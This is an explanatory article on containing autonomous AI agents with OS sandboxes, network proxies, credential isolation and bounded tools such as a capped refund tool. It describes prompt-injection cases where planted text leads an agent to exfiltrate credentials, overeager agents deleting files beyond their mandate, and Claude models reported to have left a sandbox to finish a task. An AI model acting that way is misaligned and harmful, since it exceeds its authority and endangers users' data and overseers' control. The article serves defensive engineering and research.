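# Sandboxes and limited tools as a safety boundary for autonomous AI agents

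## What does it mean to contain an autonomous agent?

An autonomous AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it has finished a task. People use agents to write and test software, sort files, query databases and send messages, often with nobody watching each step. Containing an agent means limiting the harm it can do by deciding beforehand which files it can read or change, which services it can reach, and which passwords and keys it holds. These enforced limits form the agent's boundary. Most containment methods come from operating-system security, where engineers have worked since the 1960s on running programs they do not fully trust.

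### From text to effect

A language model produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns that text into actions on a computer. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and three similar agents. The harness, which the paper calls the runtime, first assembles a list of messages and sends it to the model. The list contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored memory and the user's request. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request to do one thing, such as run a command or edit a file. The harness parses the reply, runs the tool, adds the tool's output to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches its step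 limit.

A model's command has no effect until other software runs it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a folder of five files: two project documents, two pieces of trash, and an old settings file with the only copy of some production credentials. A user casually asks for a clean-up. Suppose the model replies with a command that deletes all five files. The folder has not changed yet, because the command is still just text in a message. The harness can discard the command, hold it for someone's approval, or pass it on. If the harness passes it on, a process starts under some user account, and the operating system checks whether that account may remove each file before deleting it.

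Someone who wants to prevent the loss can therefore act at several points. Training can make the model less likely to produce the command, a check in the harness can stop the command before it runs, and the operating system can refuse the deletion when the process attempts it. Only the first depends on the model behaving well. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel, the core of an operating system that stands between programs and the machine. They require the harness, like a kernel, to protect the machine whatever its user types.

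### Four causes of a dangerous action

In an engineering post about a classifier that blocks risky actions, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes four causes of such actions: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and model misalignment.

An overeager action is a harmful step beyond what the user authorised, taken by an agent that is trying to finish the user's task. Deleting the credentials file along with the trash is an example. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) measures such actions against the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would take themselves to have authorised. Its grading scheme scores separately how far the agent went beyond the mandate and how reversible the consequences were. Qu and colleagues give a formal version. Let A be the set of actions that the prompt authorises,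 explicitly or by implication. An operation *op* is overeager when

*op* ∉ A, and *op* either changes the state of the environment or reads from a sensitive location,

where the sensitive locations are a list fixed in advance, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys.

The difficulty is A, which users rarely write down. Qu and colleagues ran paired versions of the same scenarios on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with and without a block of text that spelled out the authorised scope. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. The rate also varied with the harness, the agent product a model runs in. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs across the products tested, and the lowest rates came from a product that asks before it continues. These figures do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because Qu and colleagues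 admitted a scenario only if a careless script set off more of its traps than a careful one. The same caution applies to *SNARE* (2026), which reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, because its scenarios were also built to draw that behaviour out.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. Anthropic's examples are a shared resource that looks like a test copy and a code repository branch that the agent wrongly treats as its own. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or tool output that redirect the agent from the user's task to the attacker's. A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model for it. Misalignment can be hard to distinguish from overeagerness. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, for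 example, describes Claude models that got out of a sandbox, an environment with restricted access, to complete a task.

Any of the four causes could lead an agent to delete the credentials file. An overeager agent might remove it as clutter, and a mistaken one might take it for a duplicate. A planted note could order the deletion, and a misaligned model might delete the file for some end nobody gave it. The harness receives the same request in each case, and if the agent's account has no permission to remove the file, the operating system refuses, because the permission check doesn't depend on why the request was made. Anthropic makes the same point about credentials, which cannot leak from a sandbox they never enter, whatever goes wrong inside. The argument also applies to a cause outside the four, a user who directs the agent to do harm through malice or carelessness.

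Containment depends on the limit having no gaps. If there is a gap, the cause of a harmful action matters, because an agent that has made a simple mistake may stop at the first refusal, while an attacker keeps looking for another way through. Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

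### Supervision, limits, and what each can guarantee

Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second part is the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, whatever the cause. Better training makes failure less likely but does not change the blast radius, which grows with each new permission.

One way to limit the damage from an agent is supervision, in which a person or a second model reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it. The other is to restrict what the agent can do, so that some actions fail no matter who proposes or approves them. A reviewer can take the meaning of an action into account. If an agent asked to delete five files, for example, the reviewer could let it delete the trash but not the credentials. But the reviewer has to notice the difference, and people who see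 many such requests pay less attention to each one.

Limits work without anyone watching the agent act, but they are blunt. A sandbox that confined the agent to this one folder would not have saved the credentials, because the task required permission to delete things there. A rule against all deletion would have saved them but made the job impossible. Protecting that particular file in advance, or keeping production credentials somewhere else, would have worked. Much of containment consists of such decisions, which people have to make before they know what the agent will try.

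Defences also differ in how far one can rely on them. An enforced limit holds whatever text the model produces. Training, written instructions to the model and classifiers are probabilistic defences, which make a bad action less likely. Human approval combines both kinds, since the harness can enforce the pause but the person may make the wrong decision.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains why security engineers distrust probabilistic safeguards. They try to make each guarantee depend on a small trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for everything else to be secure. Modern processors, for instance, can mark a region of memory so that nothing stored there will run as code, and this works every time. When an agent's safety depends on its model, the trusted base works only most of the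 time, and nobody can prove that it will hold on the next input. If a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A model's defences against prompt injection are more likely to fail when an attacker can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, but 5–6% of attackers succeeded when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. Some failures have little to do with how strong these defences are. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that led it to send cloud credentials to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences look for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the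 instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented the theft: a network rule that blocked the upload, and a file rule that kept the credentials out of reach.

An enforced limit can still fail. It enforces only the rule that somebody wrote, and the software that enforces it can have bugs or sit in the wrong place. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, the file-access checks ran at the same privilege level as the code that handled untrusted input. An operating system would separate the two so that a fault in one did not undo the other.

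### Older ideas

Computer scientists developed most of the vocabulary for containment before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that it won't pass the data to anyone else. He treated confinement as a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, so the customer need not know how the program works. His list of possible leaks included shared files, the bill for the service, and the program's effect on the machine's load, which another program could observe and decode.

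*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) stated the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. They said its main benefit was limiting the damage from "an accident or error", so the principle suits an overeager or mistaken agent as well as one under attack. They paired it with two other rules that an enforced boundary relies on: access is denied by default, and the system checks every access to every object.

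A capability is a permission that specifies one resource and what its holder may do with it. According to the history *Early Capability Architectures*, Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966 in a design for a hypothetical operating system that several programs could share safely. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use the object it names, but no other object.

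Most computers rely on ambient authority, the term Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* uses for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a program on a Unix system asks to open a file, the system allows or refuses the request according to the account the program runs under. The program does not present a separate authorization for the file. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal will usually have the developer's ambient authority, including the power to delete files unrelated to the task.

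*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing record was in the same directory. When a user gave the compiler that file's name as the place to put debugging output, the compiler overwrote the record. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy proposed giving it a separate capability for each file, so that a user's request could carry only the user's authority. An agent that reads a web page with planted instructions is in much the same position as the compiler, since it may follow a stranger's instructions using the user's authority.

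### What is new with agents

Applying least privilege requires knowing what access a job needs. This is feasible for a conventional program. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can show the user a list of the permissions it requires at installation, and an outsider can check that list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has neither a developer with a fixed purpose nor a fixed program to read. It takes requests in ordinary language and in effect composes a new program for each one. Even written instructions don't fully determine what it will do. Pirch and colleagues note that a "skill", a package that describes how to achieve some goal, can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and on whatever else it has just read.

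In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745, an entry in a project's task list on the code-hosting site GitLab, saying that the work is done. Once the user has made the request, the least privilege it requires is easy to state. The agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and may touch nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so someone or something has to set new permissions. By now the agent has read text that strangers may have written, and if the new permissions depend on that text, an attacker can influence them. Wiping the agent's working memory before each new task would prevent this, but would also erase everything useful the agent had learned.

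The example becomes harder if issue 745 depends on a second issue. A good assistant would probably read both and summarise them together. To do so, it has to change its plan because of something it read on a page, which is also how prompt injection works. A permission list that blocks every such change would block this helpful one too, but a list that allows it gives an attacker some opportunity to redirect the assistant.

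Lampson's confinement problem applies to autonomous agents more readily than the principle of least privilege does. Lampson wanted to confine arbitrary programs, and he accepted that some working programs would fail under confinement. An agent can likewise be confined without anyone predicting its behaviour. Least privilege, however, requires someone to guess what access a task will need. Too much access unnecessarily increases the damage the agent could do, while too little causes it to fail at the task or keep asking for more.

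## How does a sandbox limit what an agent can reach?

A program can work on data in its own memory, but for almost everything else, such as opening a file, connecting to a server or starting another program, it has to make a system call, a request to the operating system's kernel. A sandbox changes how the machine handles those requests. The agent's command runs as usual, but some calls fail, and others return only part of what the user would see. Every program the command starts inherits the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the coding agent Codex, lists git, package managers and test runners as examples.

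### From file rules to virtual machines

On Linux, a tool such as bubblewrap can start a command in its own mount namespace, a private view of the directory tree. Bubblewrap attaches, or mounts, selected directories into that view, some writable and others read-only. If it leaves a directory out, no path inside the sandbox leads there. The Seatbelt framework built into macOS instead leaves the directory tree as it is and checks each operation against a list of rules. Landlock, a newer Linux feature, also uses rules about paths, and a program can impose these rules on itself without administrator rights.

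All three stop a command from reading or changing files outside the permitted places if the kernel enforces the rules correctly and the rules name the right files. It is easy to write rules that name the wrong files. Anthropic warns that a sandbox must follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, before it checks a path. Otherwise, a link inside a permitted folder can give a command access to files outside it.

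A system-call filter blocks whole kinds of requests to the kernel. Linux's seccomp runs a small program on each call and can reject the call by its number and simple arguments. Ordinary tools don't need every call the kernel offers, and each blocked call leaves hostile code less of the kernel to attack. A filter can also close indirect routes, such as Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that access to the socket for Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively gives a command access to the whole host. Docker then acts as a confused deputy, doing for the command what the sandbox forbids. A filter cannot replace file rules, because a call to open a file passes only the memory address of the file's name, and the filter cannot read the name at that address.

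Linux can run a command in a network namespace that has no connection to a real network. The command can then connect to outside hosts only through a relay to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards connections. In Claude Code, the proxy checks the name of each host the command requests against an allowlist. It then looks up the address and refuses names that resolve only to the user's own machine or to other local addresses, such as the one where cloud servers fetch information about themselves. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

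The proxy runs outside the sandbox so that the command cannot alter it or shut it down, and the operating system has to block every other route to the network. OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows did not block those other routes. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, describes how the prototype used environment variables, settings that programs inherit when they start, to point network tools at a dead address. This stopped many ordinary tools from connecting, but Wiesen considered the protection only "advisory" because a program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself. Claude Code also uses environment variables to direct commands to its proxy, but a program that ignores them has no other route. Plain ssh and most database drivers therefore fail inside the sandbox even if the user has allowed the host.

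This approach also requires trusting the proxy and its list of permitted domains. Claude Code's proxy filters traffic by the hostname that the command supplies and by default does not inspect encrypted traffic, so data can still leave through a permitted domain.

File rules, call filters and network namespaces all rely on the host's kernel, which the sandboxed command shares with everything else on the machine. Containers, which combine these mechanisms with a packaged set of files, usually share it too. In its deployment guide, Anthropic notes that a kernel bug could in theory let a command escape, and suggests gVisor or a virtual machine where that risk is unacceptable. gVisor is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts the command's system calls and handles them itself, making only a limited set of calls to the host. Hostile code would have to defeat gVisor before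 it could attack the host kernel directly. gVisor slows system calls, and some build tools are incompatible with it.

A virtual machine gives the agent a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several simulated ones, separates that system from the host. An agent that gained full control of the system would still need to break the hypervisor or misuse something the host shared, such as a mounted folder, to reach the rest of the host.

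### One command under four settings

Suppose an agent reads a web page with planted instructions and then issues a command that reads the user's cloud credentials file and uploads it to a stranger's server. Without a sandbox, the command runs with the user's permissions, so both the read and the upload succeed.

A filesystem limit that hides the file makes the read fail, so this command has nothing to upload. But the network is still open, so another command could send out anything in the folders the agent may read, including unpublished source code or a password left in a settings file. The limit also has to cover reading. By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts where commands can write but lets them read nearly the whole computer, including credential files. With those file rules and an open network, the theft would succeed as it did without a sandbox.

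If the sandbox limits only network access, the command can read the secret but cannot upload it. It can still write wherever the user can, so it might change the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. That script would run outside the sandbox, with a normal network connection, and could upload the secret later.

With both limits in place, the upload fails even if the file rules allowed the read. The command can write only to the workspace, so it cannot leave a script in the user's home directory to run later. Within the workspace, the sandbox also protects the configuration files that other programs load. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both limits. Without network rules, an agent can send out SSH keys, which let a developer log in to other machines, and without file rules it can escape the sandbox and reach the network.

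Even with both limits, the command can damage the workspace or misuse a host on the allowlist. The limits also don't apply to messages between the harness and the model. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that files the agent reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

### Four products

Anthropic and OpenAI combine these mechanisms differently, depending on where the agent works and who is likely to be using it.

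| Product | Where commands run | What isolates them | Files they can change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files that last for one session |
| Claude Code, local sandbox | User's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Project folder and a temporary folder |
| Claude Cowork | User's computer | Virtual machine | Folders that the user mounts with write access |
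| Codex, local | User's computer | Seatbelt, bubblewrap with seccomp, or a custom Windows sandbox | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Codex, cloud | OpenAI's servers | Container | Files inside the container |

An agent in Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, can do the least damage to the user. It runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's infrastructure and cannot reach the user's computer, so the main danger is to Anthropic and to other customers on the same servers. The drawback is that the agent has no access to the user's files and no workspace that survives the session. Anthropic spent most of its review effort on the software it had written around gVisor, since gVisor itself had already withstood years of attacks.

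Claude Code needs access to the user's files to be useful. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic added the sandbox when users began to read these requests less carefully. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, under permission rules that the harness checks, so a sandbox rule that hides a file from commands does not hide it from the reading tool. MCP servers, programs that give an agent extra tools through a common protocol, also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. When nobody will be watching, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to everything the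 process does.

If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code can also retry it outside. Depending on the settings, the retry needs approval from the user or a model reviewer, or it runs without approval. An administrator can disable these retries. The user has to turn the sandbox on, and on Windows it runs only in WSL2, a Linux environment that Windows provides.

Anthropic changed the sandbox several times during 2026. In June, its *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* told users to hide credential files by adding them to a list of forbidden paths. By October, users could also block reads from their home directory with a single setting, or replace credentials with placeholders, but credential files were still readable by default.

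Cowork serves people who do general office work. Anthropic did not expect them to judge shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that didn't require them to. The first version ran everything in a virtual machine, including the agent loop, the part of the harness that passes messages between the model and its tools. The only host folders available inside the virtual machine were the chosen workspace and a settings folder. No process outside it could decide to lift the limits for a particular command. Claude Code does have such a process, and a persuasive planted instruction or a careless click can lead it to run a command without the limits.

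Anthropic later moved the agent loop out of the virtual machine, because any failure during the machine's startup made Cowork unusable. Now Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault when startup fails. The code that the agent runs stays inside the machine, and Anthropic judges the loss of security to be minimal. That seems reasonable for the code, but the loop handles text from strangers and now runs on the host, so a bug in it matters more than before. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers to the host, partly because some had to work with databases and other programs there. The virtual machine no longer limits what these servers can do, and Anthropic treats them like any other software that a user chooses to install.

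Codex turns its sandbox on by default when it runs locally. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access unless the user enables it. They can read almost any file, as in Claude Code, so it is mainly the network restriction that prevents them from leaking secrets.

Windows has no ready-made equivalent of bubblewrap or Seatbelt, and Wiesen rejected three existing tools. AppContainer, the native sandbox for Windows apps, suits programs whose needs are known in advance, but a coding agent may call any program a developer uses. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have kept the agent away from the user's real files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it. Marking the workspace as low-integrity, a Windows label for less trusted programs and files, would have let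 every other low-integrity program on the computer write there too.

The current Windows design runs each command under one of two user accounts that Codex creates, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from one of them. To restrict writing, Codex attaches a special identity to each command, and Windows allows a write only where both the account and that identity have permission. Installing this design requires administrator rights, which the prototype did not need. Because Windows normally stops one user from reading another's profile, the installer must also give the new accounts read access to the real user's files.

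In the cloud, Codex runs each task in two phases. The setup phase has network access and any secrets the user has configured, such as passwords, so it can download the software the project depends on. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without network access. An agent that follows a planted instruction therefore cannot steal the secrets unless the setup phase left a copy behind, for example in a configuration file. The agent also cannot run tests that need those secrets.

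### Keeping credentials outside

Many tasks require a password or key while the agent is working. For example, an agent that fixes a bug may have to upload its changes to GitHub, a code-hosting site, which accepts them only from someone with permission. A program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and use it on the agent's behalf.

The cloud version of Claude Code does this for git, the tool that tracks and uploads changes to code. Git inside the sandbox holds a credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. When git tries to upload something, the proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, including whether the changes are going to the branch the user configured. If both pass, the proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request. Anthropic designed this so that code that took over the sandbox would find no GitHub token there. Cowork similarly keeps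 the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. The virtual machine receives a token with fewer powers that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own login.

Claude Code's local sandbox can mask credentials by giving a command a placeholder, which the command sends in a request as if it were the real token. The proxy substitutes the real value if the request is going to an approved host. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic. If the user has not set up decryption, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails without exposing the real token. Masking part of a file is riskier. The user supplies a pattern that identifies the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, the sandbox on Linux leaves the real file readable by default. On macOS the sandbox blocks the whole file, so tools that log in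 with it stop working.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents theft, but the agent can still do whatever the credential permits. If a token allows its owner to delete a repository and the proxy forwards deletion requests, a hijacked agent could delete the repository without seeing the token. Anthropic's git proxy reduces this danger by checking the branch as well as the login. A proxy that only replaces placeholders with real credentials has no such check, so the token needs narrow permissions.

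### What isolation saves and costs

The best-known measure of a sandbox's benefit is Anthropic's finding that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. The figure measures prompts rather than accidents or successful attacks, and Anthropic published no sample size with it. Anthropic's engineers may also configure their tools more carefully than other people do.

Sandboxes often fail to start. Since release 24.04, Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has required the user to grant an exception before bubblewrap can use a feature it needs. Codex's sandbox may not work inside a Docker container, because the container can block the system calls that set up the sandbox. In that case, OpenAI advises users to use the container as the boundary and turn off Codex's own limits. It also warns that a malicious project could then steal anything in the container, including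 the user's Codex credentials.

If a program the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, which keeps the user working but removes the protection. An organisation can instead configure it not to start. This is safer for unattended work, since nobody is there to notice that the limits are gone.

Configuring a sandbox takes continuing effort. Inside Claude Code's sandbox, Docker does not work, and some widely used command-line tools cannot verify encrypted connections on macOS. Users can exempt a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with all of the user's access, which the agent can use for anything it can make the tool do. Granting access to one more folder or host is safer when that is enough. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* makes a project writable, hides the files where developers usually keep passwords, and names each internet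 domain that commands may contact. Somebody has to write such rules for each kind of work and revise them when a project's tools change. OpenAI (2026) reports that it sets some rules centrally for its own employees' use of Codex. Employees cannot override these rules, which require a sandbox and approval for unfamiliar domains.

A strong boundary also prevents security staff from monitoring the agent as it works. Companies commonly install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software registers Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and cannot inspect the activity inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that these do not replace live monitoring.

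When an agent runs directly on the host, ordinary monitoring can report that a file changed or a connection began, but not what the user had asked for. OpenAI therefore combines endpoint alerts with Codex's own logs of prompts, approvals and tool results, which help its security team tell a mistake from an attack. But if Codex runs locally with its network access off, it cannot send these logs to a central collector unless someone permits that destination.

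### Lighter confinement for short commands

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so start-up delays add up. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists typical start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for Docker without administrator rights, 200 for gVisor, 100 for Firecracker's small virtual machines, 30 for bubblewrap, and about 6 for the paper's own Linux sandbox.

Sandlock gives the kernel every rule it can set in advance, such as which folders a command may write to. Landlock and seccomp then enforce these rules on their own. Other decisions depend on details known only while the command runs, such as which address it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address from the command's memory, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it let the kernel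 continue the call instead, the kernel would read the address from memory again, and by then another part of the command could have replaced it.

The supervisor can also tighten the rules partway through a task. Installing a package requires the network, but running the tests afterwards usually does not, so the harness can cut off access when the test program starts. Sandlock can also collect a command's file changes in a separate layer and let the user apply or discard them at the end. In the clean-up from the first section, where the agent needed permission to delete files, this would have given the user a chance to recover the credentials. Sandlock cannot take back data that a command has already sent over the network.

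Wang and Zheng measured how much sandboxing slows programs on one workstation. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a trivial command, and the same command took about 44 times as long under Docker. Redis, a database, handled 75,200 write requests a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without any sandbox, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, it reached roughly 76% of the unsandboxed rate. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle each network message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, whereas Docker added no delay. This increase is negligible for an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for a model's reply.

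Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock's security less thoroughly. Their ten checks included attempts to read a forbidden file, contact an unlisted host and exceed a memory limit, and Sandlock gave the correct result each time. This confirms that the rules work against straightforward violations, but none of the checks attacked the kernel or the supervisor, both of which Sandlock relies on to enforce those rules. Wang and Zheng still recommend small virtual machines where hostile customers share hardware.

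## How can a tool be designed so that misuse does little harm?

A proxy that only attaches credentials lets an agent do whatever those credentials permit. To set a tighter limit, the developer has to change the tool itself.

General tools, such as a shell, a database login or a payment key, have more possible effects than anyone can list in advance. A shell runs any program on the machine, and a database login allows any query its account has permission to run. A bounded tool performs a single operation that its developer chose, such as looking up the status of an order. The model supplies an order number, and ordinary code checks it, runs one fixed query and returns the status. An attacker who controls the model can only look up orders one at a time through this tool. With the database login, the same attacker might copy or delete the whole customer table.

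Developers can't count on a model to pick the narrower tool when a broader one is also available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with more privilege than the task needed in over 30% of cases.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several software frameworks for building agents and found that they let developers choose which tools an agent has, but don't check by default whether the agent is authorized to make a particular call. Developers who want to restrict arguments or totals have to write that check themselves.

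### An invented refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The shop's payment account holds £60,000 in the morning and takes in another £20,000 during the day. In one version, the agent has the payment key, which lets it refund any sale and send money to any bank account. In the other, it has a tool that refunds an existing order to the card used to pay for it, up to £50 per refund and £500 a day.

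To build the second version, the developer first chooses which operations the tool will include. The payment company offers refunds, transfers, new payees and changes to the account's settings. The developer writes code only for refunds, so the shop doesn't need a rule against transfers.

The refund tool accepts two arguments, an order number and an amount. Its code refuses the call if the order does not exist, if the shop has already refunded it, or if the amount exceeds £50 or the price paid. Each extra argument would give an attacker something else to control. For example, an attacker could use a free-text message field to send a customer someone else's address. The tool's output also needs limits, so it can report success or failure without returning any customer details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the amount of data a tool returns to the model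 as part of least privilege.

The harness sets the remaining values. It takes the card from the order record, so a stranger who hijacks the agent cannot direct the money to their own account. It could also set the customer, so that when Maria has logged in, the tool refuses every order that isn't hers, whatever anyone types into the conversation. This follows Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because the request then carries only Maria's authority.

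A limit on each refund does not limit the number of refunds. If the shop has 1,000 recent orders worth £50 or more, a hijacked agent could refund £50 on each and cost the shop £50,000. The daily cap prevents this, provided the code counts correctly. The running total has to cover every copy of the agent, or ten copies could refund £5,000 between them. The code also has to reserve the money before it sends a refund, because otherwise two calls that arrive together could each pass the check and jointly exceed the cap. A total that resets at midnight would allow £1,000 within a few minutes, £500 on either side of midnight, so a rolling 24-hour total is safer. Adding a rate limit of three refunds an hour would spread ten £50 refunds over at least three hours, giving staff longer to notice.

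A shop cannot easily recall a refund that has reached a customer's card. Its refund tool could hold refunds until the evening so that staff can cancel them, but customers would have to wait and someone would have to review the queue. Actions in other tools can be easier to make reversible. An email tool can save messages as drafts instead of sending them, and a file tool can move files to the trash instead of deleting them.

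Finally, the permission can expire. If the tool accepts an order number only while the customer's complaint is open, an attacker's planted instruction cannot trigger a refund after staff have closed the complaint.

| Agent's access | Most the shop can lose in a day | Who can receive the money |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Payment key | £80,000 | Anyone with a bank account |
| Refund tool with only the £50 limit | £50,000 | Customers with recent orders |
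| Refund tool with both limits | £500 | Customers with recent orders |

The first figure is the morning balance plus the day's takings, and it would be higher if the payment company let the account go into debt. The bounded tool cuts the worst loss by a factor of 160. The calculation doesn't depend on the model, so the maximum loss is the same whether the agent misreads the refund policy or an attacker controls it.

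Some harm remains possible, since losses of £500 a day would reach £15,000 in 30 days if nobody checked. A dishonest customer can still talk the agent into refunding goods they intend to keep. An attacker can also use up the cap in the morning and leave genuine customers without refunds until the next day. The cap does not stop the agent from refusing refunds that customers deserve or giving them false advice. Every refund above £50 also now needs a member of staff.

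A second tool can also create a danger that neither tool poses alone. An agent that can look up addresses and send email can leak the addresses. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies this problem in companies that spread permissions across several agents. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes rules that prohibit particular combinations.

### Choosing permissions for each request

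The shop's developer knew the agent's job in advance, but a general assistant with access to someone's email, calendar and files may need different permissions for every request.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from permissions that online services already define. When a user connects an app to a Google account, the OAuth protocol gives the app a token with one or more scopes, each of which allows a fixed set of operations. Several scopes often allow the same operation, as with 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar, so it can be hard to tell which choice of scopes grants the least access.

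MiniScope takes the agent's plan and computes the cheapest set of scopes that covers it. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the set includes scope *s* and 0 if it does not. MiniScope minimises

Σₛ cost(*s*) · *x*ₛ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each operation in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. The user then approves any scope the agent lacks, for one operation, for the session or permanently. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and forwards a call only if an approved scope covers it. In one example, a user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to ask the user for full access to Gmail, and the user can refuse.

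Zhu and colleagues applied the same calculation to the services that ChatGPT and Claude could connect to and found six connections with broader scopes than their functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connection requested scopes that covered 50 operations but needed only 32. ChatGPT described the connection as read-only, but the scopes allowed it to change and delete email.

The number of operations is a crude measure of danger. If one scope allows the necessary read and permanent deletion, and another allows the same read and nine harmless operations, MiniScope will choose the scope with deletion because it allows fewer operations. Developers can instead weight operations by severity, but someone has to set the weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether more than one set of scopes can have the lowest total. If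 two sets tie, the calculation does not favor the safer one.

MiniScope added only 1–6% to running time. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate the burden on users. The simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the requests, depending on how cautious they were. Real users might answer differently.

A scope usually doesn't restrict arguments, so an agent with permission to send email can send anything to anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with rules that allow or forbid tool calls according to their arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and a call that matches no rule fails. The conditions can compare numbers or match patterns, but they refer only to the current call. Progent could therefore enforce the shop's £50 limit, but the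 refund tool would have to track the daily total itself.

A language model writes Progent's first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As results arrive, the model can propose changes. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, tests whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

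If the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent requests permission to read email and post to Slack, and the approver grants it. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into requesting permission to send email, the solver detects another expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

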